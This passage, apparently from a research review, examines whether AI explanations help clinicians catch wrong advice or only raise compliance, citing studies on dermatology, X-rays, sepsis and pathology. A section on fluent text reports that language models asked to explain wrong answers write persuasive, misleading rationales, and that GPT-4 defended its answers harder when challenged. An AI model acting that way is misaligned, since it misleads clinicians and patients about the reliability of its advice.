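Participants' average trust in the system was 74 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew regard the lower score as better calibrated because the AI was right in only 37.5% of the test cases. But the match may be a coincidence, because they had picked an unusually bad set of outputs from a model that normally did much better, and nothing shows that participants would have trusted the system more if its outputs had been better.

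Some of the scepticism may have come from confusion. One therapist said the written counterfactuals "could be more confusing", and therapists averaged 70 seconds per decision with them and 49 without. A doctor who cannot follow an explanation may fall back on her own view, as the German kidney specialists did, whether or not the advice is sound.

Counterfactuals do not always make people warier. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two kinds of counterfactual with giving no explanation. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values increased people's reliance on the AI, while those that gave a single value had no significant effect. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid key information about the case. A counterfactual's form and the other information on the screen may therefore matter as much as the choice to use a counterfactual.

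### Easier to understand, easier to accept

If confusion leads clinicians to reject good advice, clearer explanations might help. *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2023) compared four kinds of explanation in a study of 41 medical practitioners. According to YangLu's *Clinical decision support*, participants used a mock-up of familiar software to confirm or reject prescriptions. For each prescription, they saw the patient's profile and the AI's recommendation, which was sometimes wrong. The explanation gave the reasons for that recommendation, the model's general logic, a counterfactual or similar examples. A fifth condition had no explanation.

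According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, participants in the chemotherapy experiment found examples and counterfactuals the easiest explanations to understand, but no kind made the AI seem more technically competent than the others. The explanations made people more willing to accept recommendations but no better at spotting the incorrect ones, so understanding an explanation is evidently not enough to judge the advice. Several participants also said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some of its decisions took so much effort to understand, and long explanations tempted them to skip the reading.

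Practitioners found counterfactuals easy here, but some of Lee and Chew's therapists found them confusing. Presentation may partly explain the difference. Lee and Chew's counterfactuals were sentences about joint measurements, and they cite earlier research in which clinicians understood counterfactuals better with graphics.

A larger study, *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), tested whether a plain clinical explanation works better than a SHAP chart. In it, 63 surgeons and physicians with experience ordering blood products worked through six written cases with an AI's recommendation, which came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. The average weight of advice was about 0.50 for the recommendation alone, 0.61 with the chart, and 0.73 with the chart and explanation. At these weights, a doctor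 who had planned to order two units of blood when the AI recommended six would order 4.0, 4.4 and 4.9 units, respectively.

The researchers present greater acceptance as a success and recommend clinical explanations on that basis. But if two units were enough, a doctor who orders 4.9 wastes more blood than one who orders fewer. The averages cover all the recommendations, so they show that clinicians complied more, not that they judged better.

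One questionnaire result points towards compliance. Clinicians rated their agreement that there was "too much inconsistency in this system" at 2.49 out of 5 for the recommendation alone and 1.84 with the fullest display. Explaining a recommendation afterwards does not make the underlying model more consistent, so the explanation seems to have improved only clinicians' opinion of the system.

The effect varied by department. In emergency departments, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 with no explanation to 0.83 with the fullest explanation, while in surgical departments it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could be chance. It is also unclear how much of the fullest explanation's effect came from the SHAP chart, because nobody saw the clinical explanation without the chart.

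Other comparisons have asked clinicians which explanations they prefer. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, for instance, collected ten clinicians' views of SHAP and two other explanation methods, used in deciding whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Preference is a poor guide to which explanation best supports judgement, as the popularity of text in *Fool Me Once?* showed. Many of the heart specialists and other staff whom Haas and colleagues interviewed liked the SHAP chart because it agreed with their experience. One said that the blood marker at the top was the one they would have guessed. But a chart can agree with clinicians' experience even when the prediction is wrong.

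### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

An explanation could instead use the concepts that specialists already use to reach a diagnosis. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that tells melanomas from harmless moles and explains its diagnoses in those terms, using text and marked regions of the image. Its explanations closely matched those dermatologists gave. Compared with ordinary AI, the system increased dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the AI. The researchers also measured accuracy, but in their summary of the results they don't claim that it improved compared with ordinary AI.

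A second experiment did find a benefit from explanations. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images while a device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on melanomas and on moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with AI advice alone, or about one more correct diagnosis in every 36 images if half are melanomas.

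This is one of the few significant gains in accuracy that came from an explanation rather than from the advice it accompanied. The dermatologists could have judged the advice better, or they could simply have agreed with it more often. If the AI were right 80% of the time, they could gain 2.8 points just by following its advice about five percentage points more often, regardless of whether it was right.

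The eye tracking is weak evidence that dermatologists did not simply defer to the AI. Their eyes stopped more often on an image when the lesion was complex or when they disagreed with the AI, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. But this happened both with and without explanations, so the disagreement itself may have prompted the effort, as it seems to have done for the intensive care doctors who stared at unsafe doses.

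Like the combination of text and saliency map that did best in *Fool Me Once?*, Chanda and colleagues' system describes a finding in words and shows where it is, so a doctor can compare the words with the image. This is a plausible reason to prefer such displays, but no experiment described here has shown that they help specialists catch wrong advice.

### Results by kind of explanation

The table combines these experiments with the earlier ones on antidepressants, breathing failure and brain tumours. Effects are relative to the same advice without an explanation, unless the table gives another comparison.

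| Kind of explanation | Effect with right advice | Effect with wrong advice | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | No clear change in the quality of decisions | No sign of more errors caught; possibly slightly fewer | Weak: one experiment with 220 prescribers and invented explanations |
| Saliency map | Little or no gain | Little or no gain, but fewer mistakes than with text alone | Moderate: three experiments, but small benefits remain possible |
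| Written rationale | Higher accuracy among students | Lower accuracy among students; more mistakes than with a saliency map among students and non-specialist doctors | Moderate for students and non-specialists; weak for experienced clinicians |
| Text and saliency map together | Gain when the explanation is mostly correct (measured jointly with the next column) | Gain when the explanation is visibly faulty; fewer mistakes than with text alone | Weak to moderate: one experiment with 85 students and non-specialist doctors |
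| Box marking the finding | Higher accuracy than with a typical example | No clear difference from a typical example | Moderate for right advice, weak for wrong; no comparison with a bare prediction |
| Counterfactual added to feature attribution | More good advice rejected by therapists than with feature attribution alone | More errors caught by therapists than with feature attribution alone | Very weak: seven therapists |
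| SHAP chart with clinical explanation | Unknown; advice had more influence overall | Unknown; advice had more influence overall | Moderate for acceptance, none for judgement |
| Text and marked regions in dermatologists' terms | Unknown; accuracy 2.8 points higher overall | Unknown; accuracy 2.8 points higher overall | Moderate for overall accuracy, none for telling right advice from wrong |

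## Do experienced clinicians judge explained advice better than novices?

Written rationales did the most harm in experiments on medical students and on doctors who were not specialists. Experienced clinicians know more, so they might notice when a rationale doesn't support the diagnosis. Or they might just be harder to persuade, and reject good advice along with bad.

### Skin photographs

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students on photographs of skin conditions. Digital Health Insights reported on this experiment. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, but the more detailed figures here come from the preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same headline figures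 for lay people as the preprint.

Each participant judged 12 images with one of four kinds of help: the AI's prediction and confidence alone, or its prediction with a saliency map, similar past cases or a written rationale. Some participants gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Others saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered their own with the AI's hidden.

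After a short tutorial, the lay people judged whether a mark on the skin was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of each person's 12 images. Among those who answered before seeing its advice, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% once they saw it. The table shows the change in percentage points with each kind of help.

| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
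| Prediction with confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar past cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a display helped when the AI was right, the more harm it did when the AI was wrong, as we would expect if the displays differed only in how persuasive they were. Written rationales were the most persuasive. When the AI was wrong, their additional loss compared with the prediction alone was 4.8 points in the researchers' statistical model, but the size of this loss is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

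The rationales came from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The researchers gave it the diagnostic model's conclusion and asked it to explain why, so it generated rationales for both right and wrong diagnoses. They also told it to list only criteria it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made the rationales sound more confident. In one case, the diagnostic model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the rationale cited the mole's asymmetry, a recognised warning sign of melanoma that the tutorial had taught participants to look for.

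### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

The physicians' task was much harder. They saw only a photograph, with no medical history, and typed their three most likely diagnoses in order. The images covered 34 conditions, and the AI was right roughly 79% of the time. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

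When the AI was wrong, no kind of help changed the physicians' accuracy by more than about two points. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors, and Columbia DBMI calls their expertise a "firewall". Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, likewise reports that clinicians caught the AI's mistakes.

The evidence for this is weak, because the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5% and had little room to fall. Lay people who saw wrong advice with a rationale lost 21.1 percentage points from an average of about 70%, or roughly three in ten of their correct answers. If the physicians had lost the same proportion, their accuracy would have dropped to about 8%, assuming they found the cases the AI got wrong about as hard as the others. The eight groups of physicians averaged 19 people, each of whom saw two or three wrong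 predictions, so the loss would have been about two answers per group, which is too few for the experiment to detect.

Accuracy also misses much over-reliance. On a yes-or-no question, a person who follows wrong advice either abandons a right answer or keeps a wrong one. A physician choosing among dozens of conditions can also replace one wrong diagnosis with another. Her accuracy for that case stays at zero, but the new diagnosis might lead to a more harmful treatment. Counting all three diagnoses on her list can miss over-reliance too, since she can add the AI's wrong suggestion and still get credit for the right diagnosis.

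The physicians used the AI's advice cautiously. With its help, they listed the right diagnosis about 60% of the time but ranked it first only 33% of the time. Many seem to have added the AI's diagnosis below their own. This would have protected them when the AI was wrong, but the AI was usually right, so they would have done far better by putting its diagnosis first.

Written rationales raised the physicians' accuracy least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. On average, clinicians did perform best without an explanation, as Zewe reports, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with rationales to 4.4 points better.

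Rationales seemed to improve the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit held when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues describe this as better calibration, but the correlation shows only that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate. All of them could still have been overconfident. Judging by the reported p-value, the 0.49 comes from only about 26 physicians.

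### Students on the same task

Lay people and physicians did such different tasks that we can learn little about expertise by comparing them. Comparing medical students with physicians is more useful because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues report that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether its advice was right or wrong.

Some participants were "deferential", meaning they were never correct when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Expertise in skin conditions was also associated with less deference.

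This measure doesn't distinguish deference from lack of skill. Suppose a physician never looks at the AI's advice and gets 11.5% of cases right. If the AI is wrong on two or three of her 12 cases, she has about a three-in-four chance of getting all of those wrong too, and would then count as deferential. Students presumably knew less dermatology, so more of them would be labeled deferential even if they gave the advice no more weight than physicians did.

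The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. Among lay people, the deferential group's initial accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. Among physicians, the gap was about 19 points. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. They may be right, but people who are bad at the task are also more likely to be classified as deferential.

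According to Columbia DBMI's summary, physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". But the preprint compares students with physicians, which doesn't show that physicians with 20 years in practice resist errors better than those with five.

### When the AI answers first

The physicians who looked resilient had formed their own view before they saw the AI's. Xu and colleagues warn that physicians are less protected when they see the AI's answer first. With written rationales, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher in the group that saw the AI's answer first, the largest increase for any kind of help. Among lay people, the share was higher by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

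The 19-point increase could also be due to chance. In groups of about 19 people, it is a difference of three or four physicians, and the margin of error is roughly 30 points either way. The main text reports no significance test for it.

Final accuracy differed between the two orders by half a point among lay people and two points among physicians, and neither difference was significant. That comparison covers all the images, most of which came with correct advice, so it could hide some extra harm from wrong advice. Still, the experiment only modestly supports the researchers' recommendation that clinicians should answer first.

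### Specialists and non-specialists reading the same X-rays

A better test of expertise is to give specialists and other doctors the same cases, which both groups have a fair chance of getting right. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Internal and emergency medicine doctors often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do.

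Each X-ray came with a diagnosis and a description of the findings behind it. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong, and the researchers wrote the findings to make the wrong ones seem plausible. No X-ray came with a diagnosis alone, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of giving reasons, but it shows how doctors handle wrong advice that includes them.

The scoring also suits the question better than Xu and colleagues' scoring. A doctor who received a wrong diagnosis was marked correct for disagreeing with it, even if she couldn't name the right one. The rates below follow from the published results.

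| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 50% | 38% |
| d′ | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The radiologists accepted more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice than the other doctors, so they were not simply more sceptical. They also rated wrong advice about one point below right advice on a seven-point scale, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower.

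Some of this gap may reflect skill at reading X-rays rather than at judging advice. The researchers did not collect answers before showing the advice, so we can't separate the two. Even so, the radiologists accepted half of the wrong diagnoses they saw, a poor result for specialists in reading X-rays.

The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, although human experts had prepared all of it. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice about half a point lower, but the label made no clear difference to their accuracy, so experts can express doubts about AI advice and still follow it as readily as a colleague's.

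### Who gains from an annotation?

Two years later, the same team tested whether marking the X-ray would help. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), they gave 223 doctors only correct diagnoses, with or without arrows pointing to the relevant area.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, annotations clearly helped the internal and emergency doctors but did not clearly help the radiologists. However, the gains were 5.7 points for the internal and emergency doctors and 3.4 for the radiologists, which differ by well within the margin of error, and the researchers did not test whether the groups responded differently. The radiologists were also already doing well, so they had less room to improve. On the hardest case, arrows seemed to help them substantially too.

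All the advice in this experiment was right, so accuracy was just how often doctors agreed with it. The arrows may therefore only have made doctors more willing to agree. The researchers thought their participants would also have failed to reject wrong advice, because doctors in both experiments agreed about equally often with right advice that had no arrows.

The non-specialists were right 86.8% of the time when the advice came with arrows and was labelled as coming from an AI. This was close to the 88.0% that radiologists achieved with advice from a supposed colleague without arrows. That accuracy could be valuable when an emergency doctor has to read X-rays at night with no radiologist available, provided the AI is seldom wrong.

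Specialists can gain as much from explained advice as other doctors do. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* describes a test in which ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors predicted whether real patients' disease would come under control, first without help and then with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. Of the patients whose disease did come under control, specialists correctly identified 68% without help and 83% with it, while the other doctors improved from 77% to 90%.

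Overall accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, with slightly more false positives. Nobody saw the prediction without the SHAP explanation, so the explanation may not have contributed to the gains. But the results don't suggest that specialists benefited less from the system.

### Does experience bring judgement or stubbornness?

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 people who worked in pathology, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a ten-second time limit.

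The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. On average, it reduced participants' error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But pathologists often need to know whether a sample has enough tumour cells for a DNA test, and the researchers used a threshold of 25% for this. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, a participant switched from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, matching the AI. In 29 others, the AI's correct estimate led a participant to switch from the wrong side to the correct one.

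Rosbach and colleagues describe the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%, which could understate or overstate the problem. The 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. The rate would be higher if it covered only assessments in which the participant was initially right and the AI was wrong. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who repeat a visual estimate after two weeks will sometimes cross the threshold without any advice. No group repeated the task unaided to show how often this happens.

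More experienced participants moved less towards the AI's estimates. The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1, much like weight of advice. Reliance averaged 0.51 and fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. This is a difference of 0.18 between the bottom and top bands, although the bottom band had only two participants. People who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less.

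This is evidence that experience makes people harder to sway, but not that it makes them better judges of advice, because the researchers did not break down reliance on good and bad estimates by experience. They warn that experienced people may underuse accurate advice. Participants overall gave poor estimates less weight than good ones, but still moved towards the poor ones.

Everyone who saw the AI's estimate also saw example images meant to explain its reasoning and marks showing the cells it had detected. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the images and marks increased or reduced reliance on the AI.

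### Differences between individuals

Averages for a profession can also hide large differences between its members. The pregnancy scan study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, examined nine sonographers and one obstetrics trainee individually. They estimated the age of a pregnancy from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head, first alone, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation showed parts of earlier scans that the model had matched to the new one, with heat maps.

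The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days without the AI to 15.7 with its estimate. It fell further to 14.3 with the explanation, but this improvement was not significant. When the explanation appeared, six clinicians became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days.

Part of this variation was in how readily people followed the AI. One clinician's estimates fell within the AI's suggested range 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. Another went from 97% to 69%, and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The first clinician's estimates improved by 7.1 days and the second's got worse by 4.4. The AI's average error was only 9.4 days, so following it more closely would usually improve a clinician's estimates, even if she couldn't tell when it was wrong.

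The researchers also measured appropriate reliance, which meant moving towards the AI's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the clinician's own and holding back when it was not. Clinicians did this 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could well be due to chance.

None of the factors known beforehand, including age, clinical experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit. But with ten participants, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderately useful predictor. Clinicians who afterwards said the explanations were helpful tended to have improved, whereas in the intensive care studies ratings of usefulness did not track behaviour. Nobody in this study was an expert at dating a pregnancy by eye, because sonographers normally do it by measuring the fetus.

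Dermatologists also varied in how explanations affected them. In Chanda and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 points overall, but accuracy rose for 34 of the 76 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. Some of this variation is probably noise, because with only 16 images, one or two different answers could move a dermatologist to another group.

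Chance may also explain the apparent differences between individuals in the 2021 X-ray experiment. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and 28% rejected neither. Gaube and colleagues call the first group critical and the second susceptible. But if all radiologists were equally critical, with a 50% chance of rejecting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would still reject both and 25% would reject neither. Among the other doctors, 17% rejected both and 42% rejected neither, close to the 14% and 39% expected if those doctors were all equally critical.

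None of the traits that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of practice and attitude to AI, predicted which doctors would be labelled susceptible. This may be because the label was based on two X-rays and mostly reflected luck. A longer test, repeated on another day, would show whether the same doctors keep missing errors.

### Expertise, difficulty or habit?

Specialist knowledge is the best-supported explanation of why some clinicians catch more wrong advice than others. Radiologists did better than other doctors on the same X-rays, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong, and a general reluctance to follow advice could not explain both results. The comparison of students with physicians is consistent with this but is much weaker evidence. Years of practice are a poorer guide. More experienced pathologists shifted their answers less towards the AI's, but nobody has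 shown that they judged its advice better.

Task difficulty probably explains much of the contrast between lay people and physicians in the skin experiment. Lay people faced a simple choice and got many answers right on their own, so their accuracy had more room to fall than that of physicians, who got few right on a very hard task. The pregnancy scan study shows that individual habit affects how much clinicians follow an AI, but researchers do not yet know whether a clinician who over-relies on one system will over-rely on another.

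None of these experiments shows that experts use explanations better than novices do. The radiologists were better at judging diagnoses, but every diagnosis came with written findings, and they might have done just as well without the findings. In the skin experiment, students and physicians saw right and wrong advice with and without explanations, but the task was so hard that the results are weak evidence about either group's ability to catch errors. Repeating it with cases that physicians can usually diagnose unaided would be a much stronger test.

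## Why might an explanation persuade a clinician instead of prompting a check?

The radiologists who accepted half of the wrong diagnoses they saw could have looked again at the X-rays in front of them. An explanation can give a doctor something to check, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this, most of which also imply conditions in which explanations would help.

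### Is a check worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people often accept wrong advice because they have decided, perhaps unconsciously, that checking it isn't worth the effort. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier. If reading the explanation is as much work as solving the problem, people may do neither and accept the answer.

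The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

Highlighting the path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, which take much longer to solve unaided, it reduced over-reliance. It also seemed to raise accuracy, so people were not simply rejecting more advice. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path but were tedious to follow, and people given them accepted wrong advice about as often as people given no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only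 15 people saw this version. People also accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Mazes are an easy test for explanations, because the path always exposed the error and anyone can recognise a wall. A SHAP chart beside a sepsis alert doesn't show so conclusively whether the alert is wrong. Explanations also don't necessarily help just because a task is hard. Physicians who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs had a very hard task, but written rationales did not clearly help them.

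An invented formula, which does not come from Vasconcelos and colleagues, makes the trade-off easier to see. Checking pays when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the doctor's estimate of the chance of an error, q is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss she would avoid by finding it, and c is the effort the check takes. L and c must be in the same units, such as minutes of work.

| | p | q | L | c | p × q × L | Does checking pay? |
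|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Explanation halves p | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60 | 2 | 1.5 | No |
| Explanation halves p and c | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |

An explanation that only reassures the doctor can therefore stop her from checking. It need not do so if it also makes the check quicker or more effective. With p at 0.05 and c at 2, checking is worthwhile once q is above about 0.67.

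If the AI really is wrong only once in 20 times for patients like this one, the reassurance is justified and the doctor is right to skip the check. But p is only her belief, and if the AI is still wrong once in ten times, she is skipping a check whose benefit of 3 outweighs its burden of 2. Most mechanisms that researchers have proposed would change one of these four numbers.

### Seeing where the AI looked, but not whether it was right

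*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify whether the advice is correct. A highlighted path through a maze lets people do this, as does a sentence from a trusted source that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace. But highlighting the words in a film review that led an AI to call it positive doesn't show whether the AI is right, because the rest of the review may be scathing.

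Most explanations that clinicians see are more like the film review. Even when a saliency map or SHAP chart clearly shows what influenced the system, the doctor still has to work out whether the diagnosis is right, so q and c stay roughly the same.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. Suppose a written rationale leads a doctor to inspect a catheter, and she finds the skin around it infected. The rationale has helped her even if the model never used that information. A complete list of a large model's numerical weights would be faithful, but no doctor could use it to check a diagnosis.

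Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations seldom expose an AI's errors. The AI can be wrong for a credible reason, such as a patient's high lactate when a seizure caused the rise. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a doctor who spots the flaw may then reject a correct diagnosis. Even if she doesn't, she has to work out the diagnosis from scratch. Fok and Weld accept that some flaws are obvious enough to help, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on an artefact outside the lung. But clinicians can miss even these, as they did when Jabbour's team showed them heat maps that highlighted bone instead of lung.

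To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 experimental results comparing people who used explained AI advice with the AI alone and with people alone. People with explained advice did better than both in all five cases where the explanation let them verify the advice. They did not do better than both in 21 of the other 24 cases. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

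The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves classified the explanations, after the results were known. Only one of the 29 results comes from clinicians. That study, on sepsis treatment, had no agreed right answers, so it could not show whether decisions improved.

Marking a location may be enough when the clinician can recognise what is there, such as a bleed or broken rib. The mark makes the check quicker and more likely to succeed, which fits the gains from boxes and annotations when the advice was right. A mark helps less with wrong advice if the spot is ambiguous. Even if the marked patch on an X-ray looks unconvincing, the patient may still have pneumonia.

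### Looking for confirmation

A doctor who sees "sepsis" and a list of supporting measurements may look only for further signs of sepsis. She still checks, but her check is less likely to find an error, so q falls. Fok and Weld add that when an explanation conflicts with people's intuitions, they often find it easier to explain the conflict away.

The evidence from clinicians is mostly indirect. Many have said they prefer systems and explanations that match their own views, but this doesn't show that the preference made them overlook contrary evidence.

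An explanation might prompt a check if it also gave reasons for another answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with people who judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Some saw reasons for both answers when the AI was unsure, and for only one when it was confident. When the AI was wrong about beer reviews, this group did better than people who always saw reasons for the AI's preferred answer. The effect was smaller on the other tasks, and no kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy compared with showing only the AI's confidence.

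### Taking reasons as a sign of competence

People may also assume that a system that gives reasons must know what it is doing, whatever the reasons are. That would lower p without any check. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues call the false impression that reasons constructed afterwards can leave "ersatz understanding". The medical students who saw GPT-4's reasons did respond as if it were more accurate than it was. It is less certain how much those reasons helped them. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), another version of the paper, gives the benefit as 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, compared with the 4.3 given earlier.

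There is little evidence that giving reasons is enough to persuade people, whatever the reasons say. In the antidepressant experiment, a placebo sentence did not clearly change which drugs prescribers chose after wrong advice. The written maze directions did not increase over-reliance either, although probably few people found them helpful.

However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had tried to keep trust out of their experiment. They called the AI's answers "suggestions" and had everyone practise with the AI and find out which of its answers were wrong. Experience like this might teach people that an AI can give reasons and still be wrong. But everyone in the experiment had the practice, so we can't tell whether the practice made a difference.

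### Fluent text

A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any answer. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that models asked to explain wrong answers often reframed the question and picked details that favoured those answers. These explanations could convince human readers, although agreement among the raters was poor. The rationales in the skin experiment came from a similar request.

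Asking the model to justify its answer may make matters worse. Walsh, writing for MIT Sloan, describes a study of 72 management consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely its replies defended the original answers. A doctor who checks a diagnosis by asking the same chatbot whether it is sure may have a very low q.

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how fluent explanations affect decisions. The participants were university students in science and engineering, not clinicians. In one experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles, and 80 of the students had help from an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. When the AI was wrong, students who saw a written rationale found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability the AI gave each option. The first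 version of the paper concluded that explanations substantially reduce people's ability to recover from an AI's errors.

The researchers later revised the paper, renamed it *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, and reported that the differences in error recovery were not statistically significant (p = .055). The first version had given the same test statistic for error recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a mistake. The evidence of harm from rationales is therefore much weaker than the original title implied, but the study doesn't show that they are harmless, since each group had only 20 students, who saw four wrong answers each.

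In another of their experiments, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and the rationales seemed to help.

| LSAT questions | Prediction only | Prediction with written rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Right answer found when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

These students did better whether the AI was right or wrong, which greater persuasiveness alone would not explain. (The published test for error recovery again repeats the statistic for accuracy, so the improvement on wrong answers is less certain than the overall gain.)

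Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to compare with a written question than with a visual pattern. If so, a rationale about a patient's notes might be easier to check than one about an X-ray. They acknowledge that the two experiments also used different models and explanations, so the medium may not explain the difference in results. The result also poses a problem for Fok and Weld, who had classed written rationales in an earlier logic experiment as unverifiable. It is hard to predict from their argument alone which rationales will help.

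Other research outside medicine has found that explanations can increase compliance without improving decisions. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes people who screened entries to a competition for socially beneficial projects. A language model's recommendations improved their decisions when given without reasons. Adding reasons made people follow the advice more but did not improve their decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) examined explanations written to be more or less persuasive. According to PulseAugur's *LLM narrative explanations don't boost human decision accuracy*, an AI-written summary, the explanations increased reliance without significantly improving accuracy.

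### Negotiating with the advice

Clinicians do more than accept or reject advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients with sepsis, using real records. For each patient, the clinicians could start, increase, reduce or not change the fluids and the vasopressor. They had no AI for the first patient and an AI recommendation for the second. For the third they also had a SHAP chart, and for the fourth a chart that ranked five possible treatments and showed how often other clinicians had chosen each.

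The clinicians rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the SHAP chart. But their choices matched the AI's about 42% of the time whether or not the advice included an explanation, compared with 33% without advice. Each percentage comes from only 24 decisions, so the advice appears to have changed about two decisions with an explanation and about two without one.

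The recordings showed much more variety. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and two always accepted at least part of it. Three either followed it fully or overruled it, depending on how sure they were. The other 12 negotiated, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but not on the vasopressor, changing the dose, or giving fluids first and waiting to see whether the patient responded. A simple count of agreement would treat many of these decisions as rejections. Seniority did not seem to explain the differences, since both clinicians who always accepted some of the advice were senior doctors.

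Explanations sometimes persuaded clinicians and sometimes led them to reject the advice. One clinician wanted to restart a vasopressor but chose fluids after seeing that few others had restarted it in similar patients. Another rejected the advice because the SHAP chart listed low blood urea nitrogen, a waste product, and they could not see why that called for fluids. Nobody knows which decision was better. The researchers chose patients for whom the AI's advice differed from usual practice.

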